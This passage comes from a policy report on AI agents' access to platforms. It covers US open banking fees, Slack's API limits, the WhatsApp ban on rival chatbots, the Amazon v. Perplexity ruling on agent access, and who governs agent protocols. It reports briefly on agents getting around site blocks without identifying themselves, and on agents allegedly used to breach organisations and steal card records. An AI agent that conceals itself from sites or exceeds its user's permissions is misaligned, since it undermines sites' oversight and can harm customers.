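The United States has a similar right in law but no working rule to enforce it. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act lets consumers obtain electronic data about their accounts, but left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). When the CFPB proposed a rule in 2023, its director Rohit Chopra said in the announcement that the aim was to give people "the power to walk away from bad service". According to Paul, Weiss' *CFPB proposes open banking rule requiring covered entities to provide consumers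 access*, the proposal covered both the pages customers use and the APIs developers use, and barred banks from charging for access to the data.

The CFPB finished the rule in October 2024, and banks sued within hours. Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* reports that one of their objections was having to build and maintain interfaces without being able to charge for them. In 2025 the Trump administration asked a court to throw the rule out, and in July JPMorgan Chase moved to charge data aggregators, the companies that connect apps to banks. Financial technology and cryptocurrency firms complained that the fees would drive some of them out of business. According to Banking Dive, their lobbying helped persuade the CFPB to rewrite the rule instead of trying to have it thrown out.

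Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports JPMorgan's argument that the fees reflected what it spent on data sharing and security. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) notes the bank's finding that only 13% of data requests came from customers making transactions. That supports charging for constant background requests, but it doesn't show that the price matched the cost. Plaid, the largest aggregator, agreed to pay in September 2025, and others followed. By then the apps that relied on these aggregators had millions of users with JPMorgan accounts and could hardly do without the data.

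The rule's first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect because a federal court had barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency rewrote it. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) calls it "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice". In August the CFPB sent a new proposal for White House review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either the banks or the technology firms to sue, depending on how the proposal treats fees.

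American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees* lists fees, security, liability and who may act as a consumer's representative among the issues the CFPB reopened in 2025. The last of these matters directly for agents. Banks wanted to limit that role to companies with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the customer's interests first. Bloomberg Government's sources expected the CFPB to leave that requirement out. If the CFPB included it, most agent vendors would have to take on a duty they don't now have, or stay out of that role.

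### Slack and the bulk use of messages

An API change has already reduced AI companies' access to data. Several of these companies sell assistants that answer questions using a customer's documents and messages, and they copy the messages into a searchable index so that the assistants can answer quickly. On 29 May 2025, Slack, which belongs to Salesforce, limited how fast outside software could read its customers' messages. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits commercial apps outside its app store, the Slack Marketplace, to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. Apps that a customer builds for its own use can still make at least 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages per request.

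An app can read a channel with 100,000 messages in two minutes at the higher rate, but needs more than four and a half days at the lower one. The lower limit made indexing impractical for unlisted apps, so Slack didn't have to ban it.

Getting into the Marketplace doesn't solve the problem for a company that sells search. Dust, an AI vendor, told its customers that Marketplace terms prohibit bulk indexing and enterprise search. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) says that the new API terms forbid bulk exports, lasting copies and use of the data in large language models, and that many customers had relied on outside apps to store and index their messages. According to CDO Magazine, the search company Glean could no longer keep a long-term index of Slack data.

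Slack's security argument has merit. An unreviewed app with permission to read messages could copy years of confidential conversations, and an outside index may keep showing a private channel to someone who has left it. Slack reviews Marketplace apps for free and offers selected partners a search API that answers queries without letting the app store messages. This is a reasonable way to reduce the risk, but the storage limit also means that each rival's search has to run through Slack's, while Salesforce sells its own AI search. A customer that trusts Glean with its own messages can't override that limit.

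Zulip's *Who owns your Slack history* (2025) makes this complaint most sharply, and notes that the Marketplace may refuse apps that export or back up messages. Zulip, which sells a competing chat service, also argued that the limits would stop customers from building internal tools, but Slack has clarified that internal apps are exempt. Slack (2025) had planned to extend the limits to apps that existing customers had already installed, first in September 2025 and then in March 2026, but it dropped the plan. New customers still get the slower access, so the change mainly hurts vendors that are trying to grow.

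### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

Meta went further on WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025, it banned general-purpose AI assistants from the app's business API and gave existing ones until mid-January to leave. The API lets companies exchange messages with customers, and AI companies had used it to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way. An airline could still use a chatbot to answer questions about flights, but as Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* notes, Meta's own assistant was the only general-purpose one left.

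In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission had opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. Meta let rivals back in for a fee in March 2026, but the Commission concluded on 15 April that the fee had the same effect as the ban, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). The Commission also extended its case to Italy.

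On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore access on the earlier terms, without the fee. It provisionally found that Meta appears to have held a dominant position in consumer messaging since at least January 2023 and to be abusing it, according to its press release, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for ignoring it, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Meta said it would appeal, and objected that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that European businesses pay for.

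Meta also argued that rivals don't need WhatsApp, since anyone can open ChatGPT in its own app or on its website. The Commission rejected this in its full decision, along with Meta's claim that technical strain justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. In the Commission's view, then, losing one route to users can seriously harm a rival even if it still has others. The Commission started from what a dominant company's refusal to deal would do to the market, whereas the American judge in the Facebook case started from a company's freedom to choose whom it deals with.

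The Commission issued its order just under eight months after Meta's announcement. That is fast for competition law, but for much of that time chatbots had been either off the service or paying to be on it, and a small developer might not have survived the wait.

### The new app stores

Companies that make AI assistants now review other people's software. OpenAI began accepting apps for ChatGPT's directory in December 2025. Most of these apps are MCP servers, some with a small visual interface. Under the guidelines it published then, OpenAI reviewed each app before listing it and could remove one at any time for any reason. Developers had to label their tools accurately and couldn't write descriptions that discouraged the model from using a competitor's app. At first they could sell physical goods but not digital ones such as subscriptions. Anthropic's directory policy had similar rules on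 honest descriptions and excluded servers that transferred money for users.

Many of these rules protect users. A reviewer might catch the false read-only labels that WebMCP and MCP allow. The rule against disparaging competitors also prevents manipulation that a traveller would find hard to notice. But the same reviewer could refuse a hotel's app because the vendor has signed a deal with a booking site, and the hotel would have no obvious place to appeal.

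On at least some plans, ChatGPT and Claude users can still connect an MCP server that isn't in the directories by entering its address. Few travellers will do that for a hotel they plan to visit once, so any agent bookings the hotel got through MCP would mostly come through the directory.

### What would be hard to take along

On an agent-native web, lock-in could affect both travellers who want to change agents and hotels that want to serve a different vendor's customers. The table lists what each could take with them.

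| Source of lock-in | What can move | What has to be rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Directory placement | The hotel's MCP server, which other vendors can list | Its approval, ranking and connected users |
| Stored memory | Text that the old agent can write out | Inferences that the vendor doesn't export |
| Logins | The traveller's accounts with each site | Permissions, which each site issued to one vendor's application |
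| Payment credentials | The card or bank account itself | Tokens tied to one wallet, with their spending limits |
| Vendor-specific extensions | Ordinary MCP tools | Code written for one vendor's interface or checkout |

An agent's memory of its user is the most personal of these. After a year of bookings, it may know that the user needs a quiet room and never takes early flights. Anthropic lets people import memories copied from another assistant, and a few paragraphs of text probably capture most of what matters for booking a hotel. EU law gives people a right to receive, in a portable form, the data they have provided, but regulators have interpreted this right as excluding what a company infers from that data. When Microsoft had to withdraw its Copilot chatbot from WhatsApp, users could export their conversations as text but couldn't transfer them to its other apps, because they had never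 logged in to a Microsoft account.

Logins could be a bigger nuisance. A token that a hotel issued to one vendor won't work for another, so a traveller with thirty connected accounts who switches agents would have to approve thirty new connections, and a site might not support the new agent. This is much less of a problem for an agent that works in the traveller's browser, because a different agent can use the same open sessions and any card saved with the hotel.

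Directory placement is the hardest thing for a hotel to replace. Software can be rewritten, and AI has made that cheaper, but a hotel can't take its ranking to another directory. If most of its guests arrive through one assistant, it will accept that vendor's terms, much as app developers accepted Twitter's. Standard tools help mainly by making it easy for a hotel to list in several directories before it depends too much on any one of them.

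### Whether the ordinary page is a way out

Unlike Apollo, which depended on a key that Reddit could make useless by changing the price, an agent in the traveller's browser needs no key and can fall back on the page. A site therefore has less to gain from harsh terms, since agents would stop using its preferred interface.

Bank data is the best test of this argument, because the apps had this alternative at first, when they used customers' passwords to read customers' pages. Banks then built APIs, which were safer, and aggregators moved to them. After that, access through the page no longer protected the apps, because banks could close it without cutting customers off. JPMorgan said in early 2020 that it would stop apps from logging in with customers' passwords, and five years later it began charging for the API.

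The same bank is now applying this approach to agents. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said JPMorgan wouldn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or act on them. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the bank refuses agents it detects using customers' banking credentials, and supports data sharing through open banking providers. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that other large American banks are also restricting agents.

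An agent that accepts this offer usually loses the ability to act on an account, because open banking access in the United States is typically read-only, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026). Meta's personal agent Muse, for instance, gets balances and transactions through Plaid, so it can tell a customer that a bill is due but would need another route to pay it from the bank's own site. Lù and colleagues warned that APIs usually support less than web pages do. This API also supports less than the bank's page, and it is now the only route JPMorgan approves.

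The bank's fears are reasonable. An agent vendor that stores thousands of banking passwords is an obvious target, and an agent that misreads an instruction could send money to the wrong person. Hong also mentions a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. That is a good reason for banks to strengthen their defences, but a ban on customers' agents wouldn't have stopped the campaign, because those agents worked for thieves.

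A bank can also limit agents without excluding them. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. The assistants could analyse portfolios and prepare trades, but customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. These limits directly address the worst outcomes. They also apply equally to every vendor the bank admits, which makes them easier to defend than a ban that still allows the bank's own agent.

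Shops have started to refuse agents too. PYMNTS reports that Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse from its marketplace in September, saying that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta controls access to WhatsApp, but its own agent needs other companies' permission to use their sites. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. Meta may have an interest in common rules because it is on both sides of such disputes, but Amazon could still refuse agents that use Poppy.

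How much the ordinary page protects an agent depends partly on where the agent runs. An agent that logs in from its vendor's servers needs the customer's password or a copy of their session, and a bank can try to detect it by looking for unfamiliar machines. An agent in the customer's own browser is harder to detect. It can wait for the customer to log in, so the vendor never has to hold the password and the objection about stored credentials doesn't apply, although the agent could still make a costly mistake.

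The law can also keep the page open, as Europe's fallback rule does for licensed payment firms. But that rule covers only payment accounts, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed dropping the general duty to maintain a fallback. American customers have no equivalent. In Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial lawyers say that the growing use of agents in financial transactions could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

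## Whether the user or the website has the legal say over an agent

A customer can let an agent into their Amazon account, but Amazon may not want it there. Amazon can try to detect and block agents, and in November 2025 it asked a court to keep Perplexity's agent out. The case, Amazon v. Perplexity, led to the first federal appeals court ruling on how American computer-access law applies to AI agents. The court sided with Perplexity because it considered the customer to be the one visiting the site, but its reasoning depended heavily on how Perplexity's agent works.

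### How the dispute reached the courts

Amazon first complained to the AI startup Perplexity in November 2024 about a feature called "Buy with Pro". PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* explains that Perplexity was buying goods for its subscribers through Amazon Prime accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies reached terms. In 2025 it released Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, which shops in the customer's own account.

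Amazon at first detected and blocked the Assistant, but the blocks soon stopped working. It wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the User-Agent string, and Perplexity refused. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had said it would use this identification to block the Assistant, which gave Perplexity a reason to refuse. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing its agent and creating security risks for customers' private data. Four days later, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

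On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Search Engine Land reports. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon and required the company to destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, suspended the order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August.

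### Why the court saw the customer as the visitor

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information from a "protected computer". Protected computers include any that affect interstate commerce, so Amazon's servers qualify. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal depended on the first requirement, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers at all.

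The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The appeals judges first considered whether Perplexity's own computers had entered Amazon's. They relied on a description of Comet in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others.

Suppose a customer asks Comet to find running shoes. The browser runs on the customer's computer. It requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as to click a button. The Assistant clicks the button, and the browser sends the next request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers exchange only screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer and never contact Amazon's servers directly.

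The judges then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so it couldn't be the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges concluded that the customer accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and that Perplexity did not access Amazon merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

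This second step is less convincing than the first. The Assistant needs direction from both the customer and Perplexity's servers, so calling it a tool doesn't settle who is using it. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters, according to a news report on Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the court did not choose between the two sides' analogies. The distinction between Perplexity and the customer rested mostly on the fact that only the customer's computer contacted Amazon.

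The court also had to deal with its own 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which Chesney had relied on. Power ran a rival social network that used people's Facebook accounts with their permission, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed authorization from both the users and Facebook. If the same rule had applied to Comet, Amazon would probably have won.

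The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because it was mostly about authorization and had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the facts also differed, because Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law, and a company that itself accesses a site still needs permission from both the site and the user.

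Another precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), helped Perplexity only partly. A lower court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook when it collected data Facebook had already sent to users, but the Assistant also clicks and buys.

The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so the judges read any ambiguity in it against liability. They worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its customers could be guilty of helping, and they thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to make people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but liability under it also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access.

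Amazon's evidence of harm was weak too. The company argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best price or product, but the court thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### What Amazon can still do

The court decided whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and the case continues. Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. They also left open claims in contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve agents, whereas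 European rules oblige banks to serve licensed payment firms.

Contract claims can be as effective as hacking claims. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

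Amazon may have difficulty enforcing its Conditions of Use against an agent vendor, because its customers have agreed to them but the vendor may not have. Amazon could still argue that the vendor causes customers to break their contracts (tortious interference) or that the agent interferes with Amazon's servers (trespass to chattels). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists both among the claims that remain possible.

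In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, and says that server evidence contradicts what Perplexity told them. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

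Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent Muse the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup saying that an unauthorized agent's continued access violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The popup gave Amazon both a technical barrier and a record that it had told the customer about the rule.

### Arguments over the store and the browser

Amazon's strongest argument is that agents should disclose that they are agents. A shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can look for unusual purchases, work with the agent's vendor on errors, or decline the business. Amazon's conditions require agents to identify themselves, and it says that neither Comet nor Muse does. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

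Amazon's security argument is weaker against Comet than it might be against other agents, because the appeals court found only limited evidence of the risk and Comet's Assistant works in a session on the customer's own computer. Amazon also complains about stored credentials. Meta says that Muse keeps credentials in secure storage and can use them without seeing them, but Meta still holds them.

Amazon also has money at stake. PPC Land notes that Comet's agent doesn't show people the sponsored products and recommendations that earn Amazon revenue. Amazon is entitled to care about that revenue, but people don't usually consider the loss of an ad view to be hacking. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

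Perplexity's supporters worried mostly about the law itself. EFF says that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones, and that developers regularly ask its lawyers about the risk, even when they only make tools that let people use websites in new ways. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. If a website could make a browser feature it dislikes a federal offence by sending a letter, the makers of ad blockers and password managers would also have reason to worry.

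Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that Amazon runs an agent similar to Comet. Its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites, and some brands have complained that Amazon lists their products without permission. A rule that let any site forbid any agent would also apply to Amazon's, though this doesn't prove Amazon wrong about Comet.

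The two sides could agree on disclosure more easily if identifying an agent didn't lead straight to a ban. Pattison and colleagues' proposal addresses this by combining disclosure with limits on when a site may refuse an agent. The August ruling gives vendors no new reason to disclose, because under it, using an agent disguised as the customer's browser is no more hacking than using one that identifies itself.

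### What customers now risk

In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether the ruling leaves Perplexity's users open to hacking or other claims from Amazon. Users would be the obvious people to sue if they are the ones accessing the site.

A hacking claim against an ordinary customer looks weak, because the customer has a valid login and *Van Buren* treats authorization as a yes-or-no question of access. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a database for a forbidden purpose had not exceeded authorized access, because the officer was allowed to use the database. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, the Ninth Circuit similarly held that downloading permitted files by a prohibited method did not violate California's law. Wu argues that the same reasoning applies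 to a customer's choice of software.

But *Van Buren* did not decide whether limits in a contract can count as gates, and it did not involve someone who kept going after seeing an on-screen message that their agent was unauthorized. The customer therefore still faces a small risk of a hacking claim.

A contract claim against the customer would be simpler, since the customer agreed to the conditions and broke one. The damages for a single pair of shoes would hardly be worth a lawsuit, so the likely penalty is a closed account. Wu notes that Amazon's terms allow it to close accounts for this, and that there is no sign in the court record that it has done so to anyone using the Assistant. Amazon loses less goodwill by suing Perplexity than by punishing its own shoppers. It could still turn to those shoppers if courts keep ruling that the vendor is the wrong defendant.

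Goldman sees problems with either outcome. If sites could enforce every restriction in their terms, people would have to check whether they have permission before visiting a page. But sites need to be able to refuse hostile traffic, and the law would have to support that without letting them claim too much control.

### Analysis: how a redesign could change the answer

No court has ruled on an agent that uses an interface built for agents, but the Comet ruling and *Power Ventures* suggest that who has the legal say would depend on how the traveller's agent books the hotel room. The table shows how hacking law would likely apply to a booking that requires the traveller's login.

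| How the agent books | What contacts the hotel's server | Whose permission probably matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page, in the traveller's browser | The traveller's computer | The traveller's, as with Comet |
| WebMCP, in the traveller's browser | The traveller's computer | The traveller's, and the hotel has offered the tool |
| Ordinary page, in a browser the vendor hosts | The vendor's servers | Unsettled |
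| Remote MCP server, from the vendor's cloud | The vendor's servers | Probably both, as in *Power Ventures* |

The hardest case is the hosted browser, which runs on the vendor's computers. Wu observes that agents are moving to this setup, and ChatGPT's agent already works on its own virtual machine. The vendor's servers send the requests, so the vendor can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most, that requests came from the user's own computer. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with buying software. RMG apparently relayed the brokers' requests through its own network addresses, which is similar to what a cloud agent does for its users.

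A vendor could respond by citing *Cablevision*, a copyright case that Goldman also mentions. A company ran a video recorder as a remote service, and the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. By the same logic, a traveller who rents a cloud browser and tells it what to book still makes the booking. That seems the fairer description when the agent does only what the traveller asked, but a court that follows the reasoning about Comet's architecture may disagree.

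The law firm Wilson Sonsini already suggests that vendors work around the ruling by avoiding direct connections between their servers and other companies' sites. If vendors take this advice, more agents will run on users' machines, where websites have the most difficulty detecting them. The law would then encourage the design that gives websites the least oversight of agents.

A remote MCP server would strengthen the hotel's position. The vendor needs a token to connect, so the hotel can clearly withdraw access by revoking it. If the vendor then found another way into the account from its own servers, the hotel could invoke *Power Ventures*, and the traveller's consent wouldn't be enough to authorise the access. If the agent ran on the traveller's laptop instead, the vendor could still argue that the traveller was the one connecting.

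The hotel could also make the vendor accept terms before issuing the token. On the ordinary page, the hotel has a contract only with the traveller, which is the problem Amazon now has to work around. A contract covering the tools would bind the vendor and could require its agents to identify themselves or stay off the ordinary page. A vendor that signed would give up much of what Perplexity won in court.

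WebMCP gives the hotel less say over agents, because anyone's agent can find the tools on an open page without signing anything. Publishing `book_room` also makes it harder for the hotel to argue that an agent had no right to book there. The hotel's terms could still restrict agents to the published tools. Then, if the hotel offered no cancellation tool, a traveller whose agent clicked the ordinary cancellation link would break the contract, quite possibly without knowing it.

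Signed identities could also change the argument about disclosure by making it easy for an agent to prove who runs it. A court may then be less sympathetic to a vendor that chooses not to identify its agent, especially if the site admits agents that identify themselves. If the site blocks all identified agents, a vendor such as Perplexity could still argue that disclosure would only have helped the site take away customers' choice.

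Wu proposes a test under which an agent carrying out its user's errand would have the user's permission wherever it runs, unless the site showed that the vendor was using the session for its own purposes. A cloud agent booking the traveller's room would then have the same legal status as Comet. A vendor that used the traveller's login to copy members-only rates into a database for other customers would also need the hotel's permission.

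This rule is better than one based on whose computer sends the request, because it depends on whether the agent stayed within the user's instructions. It is also harder to apply, because the hotel sees the agent's requests but not the traveller's instructions. Wu replies that a site can examine the traffic and get the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. A small hotel with a suspicious booking probably can't afford a lawsuit, though Amazon can.

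## Who writes the protocols, and whether open standards spread control

If 1,000 websites serve ten agents, and each agent needs its own connection to each site, developers have to build 10,000 connections. If every site and agent supports a common protocol, developers need to build only 1,010 implementations, one for each. For N sites and M agents, the number falls from N × M to N + M.

A shared protocol saves newcomers the most work. If there are already 10 agents and 1,000 hotels, an eleventh agent would need 1,000 connections without the protocol and one implementation with it, so a small vendor could reach as many hotels as a large one. Two rival protocols would still preserve most of the saving. If every hotel and agent supported both, the original 10 agents and 1,000 hotels would need 2,020 implementations in total, compared with 10,000 separate connections without a protocol.

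These figures slightly overstate the advantage of the new protocols because they compare them with custom APIs, although ordinary web pages are already a common format that any agent can try to use. Protocols also need maintenance. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the July 2026 version of MCP is incompatible with earlier ones. Whoever schedules such changes therefore controls when everyone else has to adapt.

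A common protocol makes it easier for hotels and agents to connect, but it doesn't determine which hotels a traveller hears about. An agent that can connect to 1,000 hotels may suggest three, and its vendor still decides how the agent finds and ranks them and which it picks if the traveller has no preference. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, notes that WebMCP doesn't make a site easier to discover, because an agent has to be on the page before it can learn that the tools exist. Hotels also still have to decide which agents to trust.

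### Email: an open protocol with a few large gatekeepers

In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023), Nottingham argues that open standards may be necessary to keep control of the internet dispersed but can't do it alone. Nottingham defines centralisation as a situation in which one party, or a small group, can exclusively observe, capture, control or charge for the use of an internet function. The causes are often economic. Large operators have lower costs and more data, and users go where other users already are. Protocol designers can't change these conditions, but they can make it possible for many providers to exist.

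Companies can also adopt an open protocol but restrict who can connect through it. The chat protocol XMPP lets people on different services message each other, but many of the largest services that used it didn't allow this. An agent vendor could likewise support MCP and connect only to the servers in its own directory.

Email is Nottingham's main example. Anyone can run a mail server, and servers exchange messages without a contract between their owners. But as spam defences became more complicated, running a server became so much work that most organisations now pay a specialist to do it. The large providers also use their own filters. If a large provider treats a small server's mail as spam, the small operator loses contact with a large share of its correspondents and has little recourse, while the provider's own customers may not notice.

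In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints low. The authentication methods were open standards that had existed for years, but the two companies made them compulsory in practice, because most businesses need to reach people with Gmail or Yahoo addresses. The rules were sensible and probably reduced spam. Web Bot Auth, an open method for agents to sign their requests, could follow the same course, with a few network companies deciding when agents have to use it.

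Still, email's open protocol lets people who leave Gmail keep writing to the same contacts, and keep the same address if they own the domain. Twitter's app developers never had a comparable option.

### HTML: browser makers take over the standard

The W3C was in charge of HTML, the language of web pages, from the mid-1990s. By 2004 it had put its effort into XHTML 2, a tidier language that wasn't compatible with existing pages. Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, but participants at a W3C workshop voted against it. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed their own group, the WHATWG (Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group).

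The WHATWG's members made browsers, so they could ship whatever they agreed on. The W3C adopted their draft as the basis for HTML5 in 2007 and gave up XHTML 2 in 2009. After years of two competing versions of the standard, the W3C agreed in 2019 to leave HTML to the WHATWG.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up the WHATWG's steering group. Anyone can propose a change for free, but a new feature normally needs support from at least two browser engines. This rule prevents one company from adding features on its own, but it also keeps out features that users or site owners want if browser makers aren't interested.

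The WHATWG produced a better standard, which specified in detail how a browser should handle badly written pages, so the same page now looks much the same in every browser. But few companies can afford to build a complete browser engine. Opera gave up its own in 2013, Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would do the same, and both moved to Google's. Nottingham cites browsers as an example of how a very complex standard can discourage independent implementations.

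### AMP: an open format tied to search placement

In 2015, Google launched Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP), an open-source, restricted version of HTML that loaded quickly on phones. From 2016, a news article generally had to use AMP to appear in the "Top stories" carousel, near the top of Google's mobile search results. Many publishers therefore maintained a second version of every article, whether or not they liked the format. Google also served copies of these AMP pages from its own servers.

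After complaints from developers, Google gave outsiders a role in AMP's governance in 2018 and moved the project to an independent foundation in 2019. Publishers were still under pressure to use AMP, because Google still controlled search. The pressure eased only in 2021, when Google stopped requiring AMP for the carousel. Some publishers then abandoned the format.

AMP is the closest of these cases to what hotels face today. An agent vendor could give a protocol to a foundation and still rank hotels that support it above those that don't. A hotel would have a say in the protocol, at least formally, but no say in the ranking.

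### Encrypted video: a standard with a proprietary part

In 2012, engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a browser interface for playing copy-protected video. The standard covers how a web page communicates with a decryption module in the browser, but not the module itself, which is proprietary. Google's module is called Widevine.

The digital rights group EFF objected that laws against breaking copy protection could expose security researchers and makers of compatible software to lawsuits. It asked the W3C to make members promise not to use those laws against such legitimate work. The W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved EME without the promise, arguing that companies would use copy protection anyway and that users would be safer with it inside a browser than in plug-ins or separate apps. The major browsers already supported EME by then,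 which made his first point hard to dispute.

EFF appealed, and the W3C's members voted in September 2017. About 58% supported publication, 31% opposed it and the rest abstained. EFF then resigned from the W3C. Two years later Samuel Maddock, who was developing a small open-source browser, reported that Google had refused him a Widevine licence after a four-month wait. Anyone could implement the standard, but developers who wanted their browser to play Netflix also needed a company's permission.

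In each of these four cases, control came to depend on something the open standard didn't cover, such as mail filtering, browser engines, search placement or the decryption module. The cases don't show that standards always end this way, and the web would be far more concentrated without open protocols.

### Who pays for MCP and who decides

Three different organizations host the agent protocols, and more people can take part in the discussion than can make the decisions.

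| Protocol | Where the work happens | Who can take part | Who decides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | Anyone can propose changes | The project's maintainers; the foundation's board handles strategy and money | In wide use |
| WebMCP | W3C community group | Anyone who accepts its contributor agreement | The group, though browser makers choose what to ship | Draft, in browser trials |
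| Web Bot Auth | IETF working group | Any individual | Chairs judge whether there is rough consensus; IETF leadership approves | Draft, in production use |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Block created the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic contributed MCP. The eight top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025).

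A place in that top tier, called Platinum, costs $350,000, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and all eight places are taken. Each comes with a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on how many people they employ. Organisations that don't belong to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. Nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join for free as Associates, but have no votes or board representation.

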